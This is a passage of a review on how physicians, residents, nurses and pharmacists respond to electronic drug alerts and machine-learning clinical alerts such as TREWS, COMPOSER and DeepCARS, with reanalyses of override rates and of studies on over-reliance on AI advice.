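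*Professional role and hierarchy shape adherence to electronic alerts*, a more recent study, had similar results to the Seoul and Bayview studies, although its alerts concerned laboratory tests instead of drugs. Heads of service followed 19.9% of alerts and residents 9.6%, and adherence rose with age and experience. Yet senior physicians rated the alerts less useful than their juniors did, so clinicians who follow alerts more often do not necessarily think more highly of them.

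### The study whose denominator reverses the result

*The Effect of Provider Characteristics on the Responses to Medication-Related Decision Support* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2015) studied 422 physicians and 56 nurse practitioners in primary care practices linked to two Boston hospitals, using data from 2009 to 2011. House staff (doctors in training) overrode a slightly smaller share of alerts than staff physicians, 45% against 49%. They were higher only on what the paper calls overrides per 100 prescriptions, at 0.70 against 0.39, although the paper is often read as showing that trainees override more.

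That second measure is hard to take literally. Physicians overrode 48% of their alerts on average, yet a companion measure gives 0.44 overrides "per 100 alerts" rather than 48. The figures make more sense if Cho and colleagues divided each physician's share of overridden alerts by that physician's number of prescriptions or alerts. A physician who prescribes little would then get a high rate because the divisor is small.

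The workload results fit this reading. Physicians with four or fewer patient visits a day scored 0.77 per 100 prescriptions and those with more than twelve scored 0.18, but the two groups overrode almost the same share of alerts (46% and 47%). House staff saw fewer than five patients a day on average and staff physicians fewer than ten, so much of the gap between their scores may come from dividing by the number of prescriptions.

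The regression that supports the headline has a second problem. Its coefficient of 1.10 for house staff applies only to the oldest age group, because the model lets the effect vary with age, and few doctors are still training at that age. For house staff under 33, the model subtracts 1.01, leaving a difference of 0.09. In the other age groups, the difference is slightly below zero. Cho and colleagues note that house staff overrode less often than staff physicians of the same age.

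### A null result near the ceiling

Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug Interaction Alert Override Rates in the Meaningful Use Era*, found no significant difference between attending physicians and residents in how often they overrode alerts. The 461 physicians in the study saw 2,455 alerts about hospital patients over four days in June 2013 and overrode 93% of them. "Meaningful Use" was a federal program that paid US hospitals and clinicians to adopt electronic records with drug interaction alerts.

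This result is compatible with the Seoul study. When residents override 93% of alerts, an odds ratio of 0.73 would put senior physicians at about 91%, a gap of little more than two percentage points. Chance could easily produce a gap of about two points even if each group had received half of the alerts, and a larger one once repeated responses by the same physician are taken into account. Bryant and colleagues can therefore rule out a large percentage-point difference between the groups, but not an odds ratio like the one in Seoul.

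### Nurse practitioners, nurses and pharmacists

In a study by Ancker and colleagues, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The study covered 93 family physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at community health centers in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of the alerts and overrode 99.1%, while physicians accepted 0.2% and overrode 99.8%. After adjustment, the ratio was 4.56 (confidence interval 1.72 to 12.06). The median clinician received 966 of these alerts a year, so at these rates a nurse practitioner would accept about nine a year and a physician about two.

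The difference also did not extend to the reminders that the same clinicians received about vaccines, cancer screening and tests for chronic disease. Nurse practitioners accepted 22.7% of these and physicians 21.0%, and after adjustment the two groups did not clearly differ. In Boston, Cho and colleagues found that nurse practitioners overrode 44% of medication alerts and physicians 48%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If nurse practitioners trusted software more in general, all three comparisons should show a clear difference.

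A group that accepts more alerts isn't necessarily better at choosing which ones to override. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, examined overrides of warnings about drugs that may be unsuitable for patients with poor kidney function. For renewed prescriptions, reviewers judged 55 of 150 physician overrides (37%) and 17 of 56 nurse practitioner overrides (30%) to be appropriate. With only 21 physicians and 9 nurse practitioners, this gap is not evidence of a real difference between the two groups.

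Nurses without authority to prescribe seldom appear in records of medication alerts, because they seldom enter orders. At Bayview, they saw warnings only when they entered a physician's spoken order. Alerts about vital signs reach them more often, and one such system shows how much the choice of an alert's buttons can affect a role's apparent override rate. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System (E-MEWS)* (Padilla, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule-based alert at a children's and maternity hospital in Palo Alto, California, that appeared to the bedside nurse when the vital signs of a woman in labor crossed fixed limits.

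In data from 2019 and 2020, nurses left only 13 of 2,643 alerts unacknowledged, or 0.5%. They had four possible answers:

- the physician already knew (52% of alerts)
- the nurse would notify the physician (28%)
- the nurse had provided treatment (16%)
- the nurse was not caring for that patient (3%)

None of these options let a nurse say the alert was wrong. A nurse who thought a reading came from the patient's movement still had to choose one of the four or leave the alert unanswered. If Bayview's physicians had been offered only these answers, their override rate would also have been close to zero. Padilla and colleagues caution against treating the high response as proof that nurses had no alert fatigue. They did not check how often "will notify" led to a call.

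Records of pharmacists' responses are even scarcer. The six pharmacists at Bayview received 21 warnings in total and accepted two, so the confidence interval for their odds ratio is wide, from 0.67 to 14. *Evaluation of overridden drug utilization review DUR alerts in an ambulatory pharmacy* examined alerts that outpatient pharmacists overrode while reviewing prescriptions. Pharmacists overrode between 1 and 89 alerts in a single review, with a median of 2, and gave written reasons for only 1.2% of their overrides of drug interaction alerts. The study attributes many overrides to habit. Because it included only overridden alerts, it provides no override rate to compare with prescribers'.

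### Whether trainees' overrides were worse

A higher override rate among trainees would be more worrying if their overrides were also less often appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) offers a small test of this, using drug interaction alerts from the same Boston network and years as Cho and colleagues' study. Reviewers assessed eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, 496 in all, and judged 68.2% appropriate.

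| Group | People | Overrides judged appropriate | Appropriate overrides with the intended action carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff physicians | 31 | 143 of 248 (58%) | 67 of 143 (47%) |
| Residents | 7 | 39 of 56 (70%) | 21 of 39 (54%) |
| House officers and fellows | 4 | 25 of 32 (78%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| Nurses | 9 | 59 of 72 (82%) | 49 of 59 (83%) |

Of the 11 trainees' overrides, 73% were appropriate, compared with 58% for staff physicians. The difference across all the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and with so few trainees, one or two of them could have produced it. The study included only heavy overriders, so its results cannot describe typical residents or senior physicians.

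The last column shows how often clinicians did what their override implied, such as ordering a blood test after choosing "will monitor as recommended". Groups differed significantly (p < 0.001), and staff physicians did so least often. Across all groups, when clinicians had a sound reason for the override and said they would monitor the patient, they did so in only 43 of 121 cases. Senior physicians may have delegated some of this work or relied on tests done elsewhere, which the charts might not show.

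Whether an override counted as appropriate in this study also depended on which drugs the clinician prescribed. An expert panel classed overrides as inappropriate for whole groups of drug pairs, including sildenafil with tamsulosin, a combination that can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. Men often take these drugs for erectile and prostate problems, so a physician with many older male patients would accumulate inappropriate overrides faster than a colleague with equal judgment and younger patients.

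### Repeated alerts and the case against simple desensitization

Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% fall in the likelihood that a clinician would accept any given one (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). At that rate, a clinician who received two more reminders per visit than a colleague would accept about half as large a share. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the proportion of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients and visits had no measurable effect.

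This pattern fits cognitive overload better than desensitization. If desensitization were the main cause, clinicians should accept a new reminder most often in its first months and less often later. The researchers tested this on six reminders that the health centers introduced during the study, using monthly acceptance rates from 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. That fall could also have occurred because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere later in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for about six months and then declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

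The six alerts tested were all reminders. The test could not have detected a similar decline for drug alerts, because clinicians already accepted fewer than 1% of them. The health centers had also used the same record system since 2003, so clinicians may have stopped paying attention to alerts in general before any of the six appeared. After overriding a drug alert the first time, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient, compared with 58.4% after accepting it. This could reflect habit or a sound decision that still applied.

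Other records do show clinicians becoming less responsive to alerts over time. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which physicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In Seoul, overrides began to rise faster after a year, but Cha and colleagues found that the system was also issuing more alerts by then. Adherence to the laboratory alerts in *Professional role and hierarchy shape adherence to electronic alerts* also fell over time. Clinicians probably become desensitized to some alerts, but this does not explain the New York clinicians' high override rates.

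### Knowledge, workload, instructions and case mix

Senior physicians' knowledge could raise their override rate if they dismiss warnings about risks they already know, or lower it if they recognize serious interactions more quickly. The Seoul and Bayview results suggest that experience doesn't mainly lead physicians to dismiss alerts. But if residents overrode more because they knew less, their overrides should be less appropriate, and the limited evidence from Boston suggests they were, if anything, more appropriate.

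*Pharmacotherapeutic actions related to drug interaction alerts* reports a Swedish questionnaire from late 2023 in which 55 interns and 69 residents in family medicine considered a fictional patient whose ten drugs triggered 11 interaction alerts. The questionnaire recorded only what they said they would do. In each group, 96% would have acted on the interaction between repaglinide, a diabetes drug, and clopidogrel, which prevents clots. For omeprazole, a stomach drug with less serious interactions, 71% of interns and 83% of residents would have acted. Even the least experienced doctors recognized the serious warning, so when residents at a hospital override 97% of warnings, the cause is probably something other than poor knowledge of pharmacology.

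Workload, measured by the number of patients, explains little about overrides. It made no difference in New York, or in Boston when the outcome was the simple share of alerts overridden. At Bayview, clinicians accepted 2.8% of warnings between midnight and 6 a.m. and 4.6% in the afternoon, but the time of day no longer mattered after adjustment. The number of alerts is a more plausible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. Bryant and colleagues found no significant link between a physician's alert count and override rate, but their physicians saw only 1.3 alerts a day. The Bayview regression adjusted for how often each drug triggered warnings but not for how many warnings each clinician received. Fellows there also accepted few warnings despite receiving about as many as attendings, so alert volume cannot explain the whole pattern.

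None of these studies recorded who chose the treatment, so they cannot directly test whether residents override alerts because a senior physician has already chosen the drug, but the contrast between settings suggests this may happen. Residents overrode alerts more often than most senior physicians in the Seoul and Bayview hospitals, where residents enter most of the orders, but slightly less often in Boston primary care. The Bayview paper cites an earlier primary care study, by Weingart and colleagues, in which residents were more likely than staff physicians to erase an order after a warning. Residents in a clinic may have more freedom to change a prescription than residents entering a ward team's plan.

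Bayview's nurses complicate that explanation because they also entered other people's decisions, yet accepted warnings about twice as often as residents did. They may have found it easier to stop and ask, since the physician had just given the order aloud. They also saw only about six warnings each in nearly seven months, so each warning was unusual. A better test would link each resident's orders to the supervising physician and check whether a resident's override rate changes from one supervisor to another.

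Case mix explains part of the gap between attendings and residents at Bayview. Before adjustment, attendings' odds of accepting a warning were 2.27 times those of residents. Adjusting for the ward, patient, drug and type of warning reduced the ratio to 1.83, removing about a quarter of the difference on a logarithmic scale. In Seoul, adjustment removed almost none of the difference, even though override rates varied widely by patient. Physicians there overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients, 69% for the least ill, and 86% for patients with cuts.

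Neither study measured how many of each group's alerts were correct, which may be the most important part of case mix. If two groups both override 90% of false alerts and 10% of correct ones, a ten-point difference in PPV would, by the override formula, produce the eight-point gap between residents and faculty in Seoul. Senior physicians who ordered drugs themselves mainly in unusual cases could easily have received more accurate alerts than residents who entered routine prescriptions all day.

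## Hospital records of machine-learning alerts

Published logs of machine-learning alerts rarely show how senior the users were. Studies of drug warnings in Seoul, Baltimore and Boston compared residents with senior physicians, but the published figures for the main machine-learning systems don't allow that comparison. The analysis of responses to TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis model, had no data on providers' professional backgrounds. In San Diego, COMPOSER alerted only nurses. A study of mortality alerts covers only hospitalists, and the records of DeepCARS, which predicts cardiac arrest, come from a South Korean hospital during a mass resignation of residents.

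Evidence from live use is also limited. Only eight of the 20 studies in the systematic review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* evaluated a tool in live or prospective use. The available logs show how responses vary with the place of work, the time of day and recent use of the alert. The TREWS logs can also be used to estimate discernment.

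### How providers answered TREWS

Johns Hopkins introduced TREWS in stages at five hospitals in Maryland and the Washington area, and the team analyzed its alerts from April 2018 to March 2020. The alerts were displayed passively, as an icon in the clinician's patient list. A provider who clicked the icon could see the factors behind the alert and record whether the patient had sepsis at that moment. A nurse could screen the alert first and escalate it to a provider.

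TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and raised 31,591 alerts, according to Henry and colleagues. Providers evaluated 89% of the alerts, including 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the evaluated patients and dismissed the alert for the other 62%. If unevaluated alerts also count as overrides, the override rate is 66%.

An 89% response rate is high for a display that nobody had to answer. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a large health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. The article attributes this partly to alert fatigue, but gives a figure for only one year. The two systems also differ in accuracy, display and local support, so the gap has no single obvious cause. Johns Hopkins and two of the TREWS developers had a financial interest in the system's success because they are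 entitled to revenue from the company that licensed it.

The team's preprint also counts the confirmed patients who met sepsis criteria that the researchers applied to the records afterwards. The other cells in this table can be calculated from the published totals.

| Patients with an evaluated alert | Provider confirmed sepsis | Provider dismissed the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Met the criteria for sepsis | 5,388 (71%) | about 2,200 (29%) |
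| Did not meet them | about 5,260 (25%) | about 15,400 (75%) |

Providers therefore dismissed 75% of false alerts (s) and 29% of correct ones (m). That gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a c close to zero, so they had some ability to tell false alerts from correct ones and no general tendency to dismiss alerts. The Seoul physicians were clearly more inclined to dismiss, with a c of about 0.9 for passive drug alerts.

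Whether a c of zero is the right cutoff depends on how often alerts are correct and how much harm each kind of error does. About 27% of the evaluated TREWS alerts were correct. At that rate, the providers' cutoff would be best if ignoring a correct alert did about two and a half times as much harm as acting on a false one. Ignoring a correct sepsis alert probably does much more harm than that, so the providers probably dismissed alerts too readily.

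Two features of the data could distort this estimate, in opposite directions. The sepsis criteria included orders that indicate a suspected infection. Providers are likely to place these orders after confirming an alert, which inflates d′. Providers recorded only whether the patient had sepsis at that moment. If the patient developed sepsis a few hours later, a correct answer of "no sepsis" would count as a wrong dismissal, which lowers d′.

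### Who answered TREWS in time

The team examined which alerts providers evaluated within three hours, using data from 3,775 patients with sepsis. None of these patients had an antibiotic order before the alert, and all received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. Providers evaluated 3,035 of the alerts (80%) within the three hours.

The strongest predictors of a timely answer were where the provider worked and whether they had recently used the alert. Providers in emergency departments were 1.22 times as likely as those on inpatient wards to answer in time (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 1.32). Recent users of the alert were also 1.22 times as likely as other providers to answer in time (1.19 to 1.26). If 70% of alerts would otherwise receive a timely answer, a ratio of 1.22 would raise the share to about 85%.

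"Experience" in this analysis means experience with TREWS, so a resident who had recently answered an alert would count as more experienced than a senior physician who had never opened one. The team knew each provider's type and history with the tool but knew nothing more about their background or attitude to decision support.

The link with recent use may arise because providers learn to trust the alert by using it, or because people who like such tools answer both the earlier alert and the later one. Working in an emergency department could also contribute, since most patients' first alerts occurred there and providers there saw more alerts. To separate learning from lasting differences between people, researchers would need to follow the same providers from their first alert or randomly assign some of them extra practice.

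Providers were less likely to answer alerts in time when their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours, but a high number of new admissions made no clear difference. Similarly, acceptance of the rule-based reminders in New York fell with the number of reminders but not with the number of patients. Providers were also more likely to answer on time between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m., and for patients over 70.

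### Dismissed alerts on patients who had sepsis

Providers can evaluate an alert promptly but incorrectly. To study such errors, the team selected 2,463 alerts that providers had evaluated within three hours, all for patients who met the criteria for sepsis. To make it more likely that the patients really had sepsis, the team also required that they had received antibiotics for at least four consecutive days, or until death, discharge to a hospice or transfer to another hospital. Providers had confirmed 1,751 of the alerts and dismissed 712, or 29%.

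After adjustment for the other factors, providers were more likely to dismiss the alert when the patient was younger or lacked key symptoms of sepsis. They were also more likely to dismiss it when the patient was severely ill, perhaps because other acute problems could explain the abnormal results. Providers were less likely to believe the alert when sepsis was not yet obvious, which is when an early warning should be most useful.

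Emergency providers and recent users, who were more likely to answer alerts in time, were also less likely to dismiss correct ones. The analysis covered only patients with sepsis, so it does not show whether these groups were better at telling correct alerts from false ones. They may also have confirmed more false alerts. The team had no measure of whether TREWS led to unnecessary antibiotics.

Providers dismissed correct alerts more often between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m., even after adjustment for how the patients presented. The team suggests that emergency departments are busier in the evening and that dismissing an alert may seem quicker than completing the page. Night staff may also be less senior, but the study had no data to test this. At Bayview, which later became one of the five TREWS hospitals, time of day had made no difference, after adjustment, to whether providers accepted drug warnings.

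The analysis also leaves out some of the most serious errors because it includes only patients who received antibiotics within 24 hours of the alert. It would exclude a patient who went untreated for two days after a provider dismissed the alert. The 29% therefore describes dismissals that someone corrected fairly soon, or cases in which the provider treated an infection without calling it sepsis.

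The median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter for alerts that providers confirmed within three hours than for alerts they dismissed or did not evaluate in that time. The alert may have caused part of that difference. But a provider who already suspects sepsis is likely both to confirm the alert and to order antibiotics quickly, so the difference also reflects how obvious each case was.

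### Nurses' answers to COMPOSER

COMPOSER's alerts went to emergency nurses, who answered nearly all of them. Boussina and colleagues counted about 235 alerts a month between December 2022 and April 2023, or 1.65 per nurse. The nurses' responses stayed consistent over the five months, with no sign of alert fatigue. But this is a weak test of whether nurses would tire of the alert, because each nurse saw only about eight in that period, while the median clinician in the New York study received 966 drug alerts a year.

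Boussina and colleagues also compared how long patients with sepsis waited for antibiotics, depending on how the nurse answered the alert. They adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, organ function and the number of patients in the department. The table shows how much sooner patients received antibiotics with each answer than when the nurse closed the alert without answering.

| Nurse's answer | Hours sooner | 95% confidence interval |
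|---|---|---|
| Will notify MD immediately | 20.0 | 7.5 to 32.4 |
| Sepsis treatment/workup in progress | 19.2 | 4.6 to 33.7 |
| No infection suspected | 13.2 | −0.1 to 26.6 |

Boussina and colleagues suggest that fewer patients with sepsis died after COMPOSER's introduction partly because physicians were notified earlier. A phone call could speed up treatment, but the results for the other two answers suggest that much of the 20-hour gap has a different cause. Patients already being treated had almost the same advantage, although the nurse had no need to prompt their treatment. Even patients whose nurse suspected no infection appeared to receive antibiotics about 13 hours sooner.

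Unanswered alerts were probably unusual in some way that the adjustment missed. Fewer than 70 of the roughly 1,150 alerts (about 5.9%) went unanswered, and only some of the patients involved had sepsis, which helps explain the wide confidence intervals.

Comparing two answers that nurses actively chose is more informative. For an 80-year-old man with a given level of illness, the model predicted 7.7 hours from triage to antibiotics if the nurse chose to notify a physician and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. The nurse's call could explain the gap of almost seven hours, but nurses may also have called about patients whose infection was already apparent and whom physicians would have treated sooner anyway.

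### When nurses and physicians receive the same score

Clinicians who are called about a score can find it more useful than those who have to make the call. *Clinical Implementation of an AI Early Warning System Algorithm* (Meehan, Core and colleagues, 2024) describes a Mayo Clinic pilot of Epic's Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score from 0 to 100 for the risk of death, cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care. Nurses and providers could both see the score, and nurses had to alert a provider when it newly exceeded 60.

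In a survey after the pilot, 59% of 44 nurses said the score had not helped with clinical care, compared with 19% of 47 providers. Scores above 60 had a positive predictive value of 17.6%, or almost five false warnings for each correct one. Nurses had to pass on these warnings, although they already had a simpler rule-based score for the same purpose and preferred it. Providers might well value having someone else watch the score.

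Meehan and colleagues surveyed opinions and did not count how often nurses made the required calls, so a nurse who disliked the score may still have reported every high reading. The contrast between nurses and physicians matters for override rates because both groups could see the same score but had different work to do when it rose. If a log of such a system showed nurses dismissing more alerts than physicians, the cause could be this division of work rather than lower trust in machine learning.

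### Nurses who agreed with an AI triage score

Triage nurses decide how urgently each new patient needs care. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (NEJM AI, 2025), R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues studied more than 174,000 visits to three emergency departments in the northeastern United States between 2020 and 2023. Their tool was a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. It used information such as the patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and medical history to recommend a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

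The nurse saw the AI's recommended triage level with a short written explanation, recorded whether they agreed, and then assigned a level. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news account of the study, quotes its finding that nurses with high agreement generally identified patients who needed urgent care better than the AI alone, while nurses with low agreement always did worse than the AI.

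Accurate nurses will tend to agree with an accurate tool even if they never look at it, so their higher agreement doesn't show that nurses should agree more often. Suppose triage had only two levels, urgent and not urgent, and the AI chose correctly for 80% of patients. One nurse is right 90% of the time and another 60%, both ignore the AI, and their mistakes are unrelated to its mistakes. The first nurse will agree with the AI in 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and the second in 56% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). The more accurate nurse agrees with the AI more often, although it influenced neither of them.

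Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses who agreed with the tool more often may simply have had better clinical judgment. Case mix could also contribute, because a nurse whose patients mostly have clear-cut problems will agree with the tool more often and make fewer errors than one with many ambiguous cases.

A nurse who always agreed with the AI would perform exactly as well as it did on the same patients, so nurses can outperform it only by disagreeing with it. Because the high-agreement group did outperform the AI, its disagreements must have improved its triage overall. The low-agreement group's disagreements made its triage worse overall, and on these measures those nurses would have done better by copying the AI. Telling all nurses to agree more could help the low-agreement group but remove the high-agreement group's advantage.

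Taylor and colleagues compared the departments before and after the tool was introduced. Afterward, nurses put nearly 50% more patients in the two least urgent levels, and critically ill patients reached critical care sooner. Because the comparison covers the tool's introduction as a whole, it doesn't show whether agreeing with the recommendations improves triage. To test that, researchers could ask nurses for a level before showing them the recommendation and then record any change. Hospitals could also show the recommendation for a random selection of patients.

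Some of the researchers also had commercial ties. Scott Levin, the study's last author, was a senior director at Beckman Coulter Diagnostics when he co-wrote *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (Hinson and Levin), according to its author note. That article describes the development and sale of a triage tool from Johns Hopkins. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation of the triage product TriageGO, lists Levin and two of his co-authors from the earlier study at Danaher Diagnostics.

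### Hospitalists and predictions of death

Hospitalists dismissed a much smaller share of alerts about the risk of death. *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, a preprint by Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026), analyzed a deep-learning model that identified hospital patients at high risk of dying. Its alerts prompted hospitalists to discuss the goals of care with the patient, such as whether to attempt resuscitation. Hospitalists could record whether they agreed with an alert. They did so for 1,830 alerts between December 2020 and December 2024, and disagreed with 15.7% of them.

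That figure excludes unanswered alerts, so the override rate could be much higher if they were counted as overrides. Agreeing with the alert also required less than accepting a drug warning does, because a hospitalist could agree that a patient was at high risk without changing an order or starting treatment. Hospitalists disagreed more often when patients were younger, were less severely ill, or had certain diagnoses, including COVID-19.

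Saleska and colleagues tested whether these judgments improved the prediction of death within 30 days. The alert applied to patients whose predicted risk was at least 25%. The researchers compared narrowing that group to patients whose hospitalist agreed with the alert with raising the threshold to 50%. Both methods had an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.55 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

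For a yes-or-no answer, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A value of 0.55 to 0.57 therefore means that hospitalists agreed with alerts only about 10 to 14 percentage points more often for patients who died than for patients who survived. Selecting patients by hospitalist agreement identified more of those who later died than using the higher threshold did, but it was less accurate overall because it also included more patients who survived.

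This is a hard test of clinical judgment because the model had already selected patients at high risk, which removed the easiest distinctions, those between very sick and fairly healthy patients. Also, most patients with a 25% risk survive, so a hospitalist who agrees that a patient's risk is at least 25% is not wrong if that patient survives. The result suggests that hospitalists' answers would make a poor filter for this model, but not that they are poor at prognosis in general.

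Patients whose hospitalist agreed with the alert were substantially more likely to have a documented discussion about goals of care, a referral to palliative care or a change in their resuscitation orders. The researchers used inverse probability weighting to make the two groups more alike in their recorded characteristics. This method gives more weight to patients whose hospitalist's answer was unlikely based on those characteristics. Weighting can't adjust for anything missing from the record, such as how frail a patient looked or whether the family had already asked about palliative care. Such factors could lead a hospitalist both to agree with the alert and to start the conversation.

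### DeepCARS in a hospital short of residents

DeepCARS uses deep learning to predict cardiac arrest in patients on general wards. Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea introduced it in November 2023. When a patient's score reaches the alert threshold of 91, the system texts both the attending physician and the ward's nurse station. *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 830 patients who first reached that score between March 2024 and February 2025.

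The researchers inferred physicians' responses from the care that followed, as the log did not record whether physicians agreed with the alerts. They counted a transfer to intensive care, a specialist consultation or a formal decision to forgo life-sustaining treatment as active intervention, and everything else as observation. By this definition, 489 patients (58.9%) received an active intervention and 341 did not.

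The remaining 41.1% is not an override rate, because an attending physician may have examined the patient, found a temporary cause for the abnormal vital signs and decided to wait, or a physician may have arranged an intervention before reading the message. Interventions were more likely at higher scores. After adjustment, patients with a score of at least 94 had about 3.5 times the odds of receiving one. Physicians may have responded to the score or to the signs of illness that raised it.

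Patients who received active intervention died more often than those in the observation group. The paper's abstract reports hospital mortality of 34.8% with intervention and 9.7% with observation, but its results section reports 38.2% and 1.8%. Jang and colleagues interpret the higher mortality in the intervention group as evidence that physicians could identify which alerts were serious, perhaps by considering frailty, dementia and other factors that the model does not use.

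The contrast probably overstates this ability. One form of "active intervention" was a decision to forgo resuscitation, mechanical ventilation and intensive care, and 65.5% of patients with such a decision died. Physicians make these decisions because they expect the patient to die, and withholding the treatments can make death more likely. Mortality was 3.3% among patients who received only a consultation, much closer to the rate in the observation group. In a better test, physicians would rate each alert as soon as it arrived, and researchers would then compare the ratings with later cardiac arrests or unplanned transfers.

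Residents across South Korea resigned in large numbers in 2024, and the hospital's working beds fell from 1,178 to 880. The records therefore come from a short-staffed hospital where alerts went to attending physicians. With fewer intensive care staff, some physicians may have chosen observation for patients they would have transferred in another year. A comparison with records from before or after the shortage could test this, but it could not separate the effect of the physicians' seniority from that of the shortage of beds and staff.

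### Use of an AI tool over a shift

Emergency physicians may use AI less as a shift goes on. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several large language models. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units of an emergency department, only one of which had the tool. The odds that a physician would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83).

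With an effect of that size, a physician who had an 80% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have about a 52% chance after four hours and about a 22% chance after eight. Use also fell over the whole trial, from 68% to 30%.

Physicians chose whether to open SHAKED, and leaving it closed is most like never opening an alert, so this result is not evidence that they override more alerts late in a shift. It suggests that hospitals should record how long a physician has been on shift as well as the time of day. A physician who answers an alert at 10 p.m. may have just arrived or may have been working since noon. The TREWS analysis divided alerts by time of day, so its higher dismissal rate in the evening and at night could include physicians in both situations.

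Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but an association with hours worked does not show that fatigue caused it. Late in a shift, physicians may be finishing with patients they have already assessed, preparing to hand over to colleagues, or dealing with a more crowded department. Use could have fallen over the four weeks because the tool lost its novelty or because physicians decided it was not worth their time.

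That judgment may have been reasonable. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but the average patient stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Physicians' odds of opening the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they kept using it where they thought it helped. A physician who opens a tool only for certain decisions will have a low rate of use, but this is not disuse if the tool adds little to other decisions.

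## Experiments in which the correct answer is known

Hospital records seldom show which alerts were correct. In an experiment, researchers decide beforehand which advice is correct, so they can count separately how often people accept wrong advice, a sign of over-reliance, and how often they dismiss correct advice.

Most of these experiments test diagnostic advice, not live alerts. Participants, often online, look at an image or read a short case, see a suggestion presented as coming from an AI, and give a diagnosis. The suggestions come from machine-learning models, large language models or the researchers, never from a rule-based alert. The experiments described here appeared between 2021 and 2026.

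### Evidence that contradicted the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would learn from their patients' recoveries that an AI was wrong. They recruited physicians online and, after excluding those who failed attention checks, analyzed data from 105 in a first experiment and 118 in a second. Each physician decided, one patient at a time, whether to give 60 fictitious patients an unproven drug for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classed 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered.

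The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: drug's effectiveness, rated 0–100 | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
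| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: drug's effectiveness, rated 0–100 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices helped to hide the error. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other group, which seemed to confirm the labels. To see the mistake, a physician had to look only at the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups. Treatment choices cannot explain the result of the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often whatever the physicians did, yet the physicians still rated the drug about 20 points more effective for patients with the favorable label.

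The AI accounts for only part of the error in the second experiment. Physicians rated the useless drug 47 even for patients the AI had labeled less sensitive. People often credit an ineffective treatment when most patients recover anyway.

Physicians rated the reliability of the AI's classification only in the first experiment. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, above the midpoint, but those who gave higher ratings did not follow the labels more closely. Vinas and colleagues recorded how long each physician had practiced (an average of 13 years in the first experiment and 11 in the second) but report no analysis of whether experience mattered.

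An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, so being a physician gave no obvious protection. Clinical knowledge was unlikely to help much because the disease was invented. Deferring to an official-looking classification may also be a sensible default for a physician who knows nothing else about the patient. The final ratings are harder to defend, because each physician had seen 60 outcomes by then.

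### Mistakes people would have made anyway

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment with 59 registered nurses and nine physicians, run in August and September 2025. Each participant judged 21 short cases that came with a diagnosis and recommendation from a large language model. The researchers had made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones.

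In signal detection terms, the participants could partly tell right advice from wrong (d′ of about 1) but leaned towards accepting it (c of about −0.5), whereas the Seoul physicians who received passive drug alerts leaned strongly towards dismissing them. Participants accepted half of the wrong advice even though they lost points for each mistake and learned the right answer after every case.

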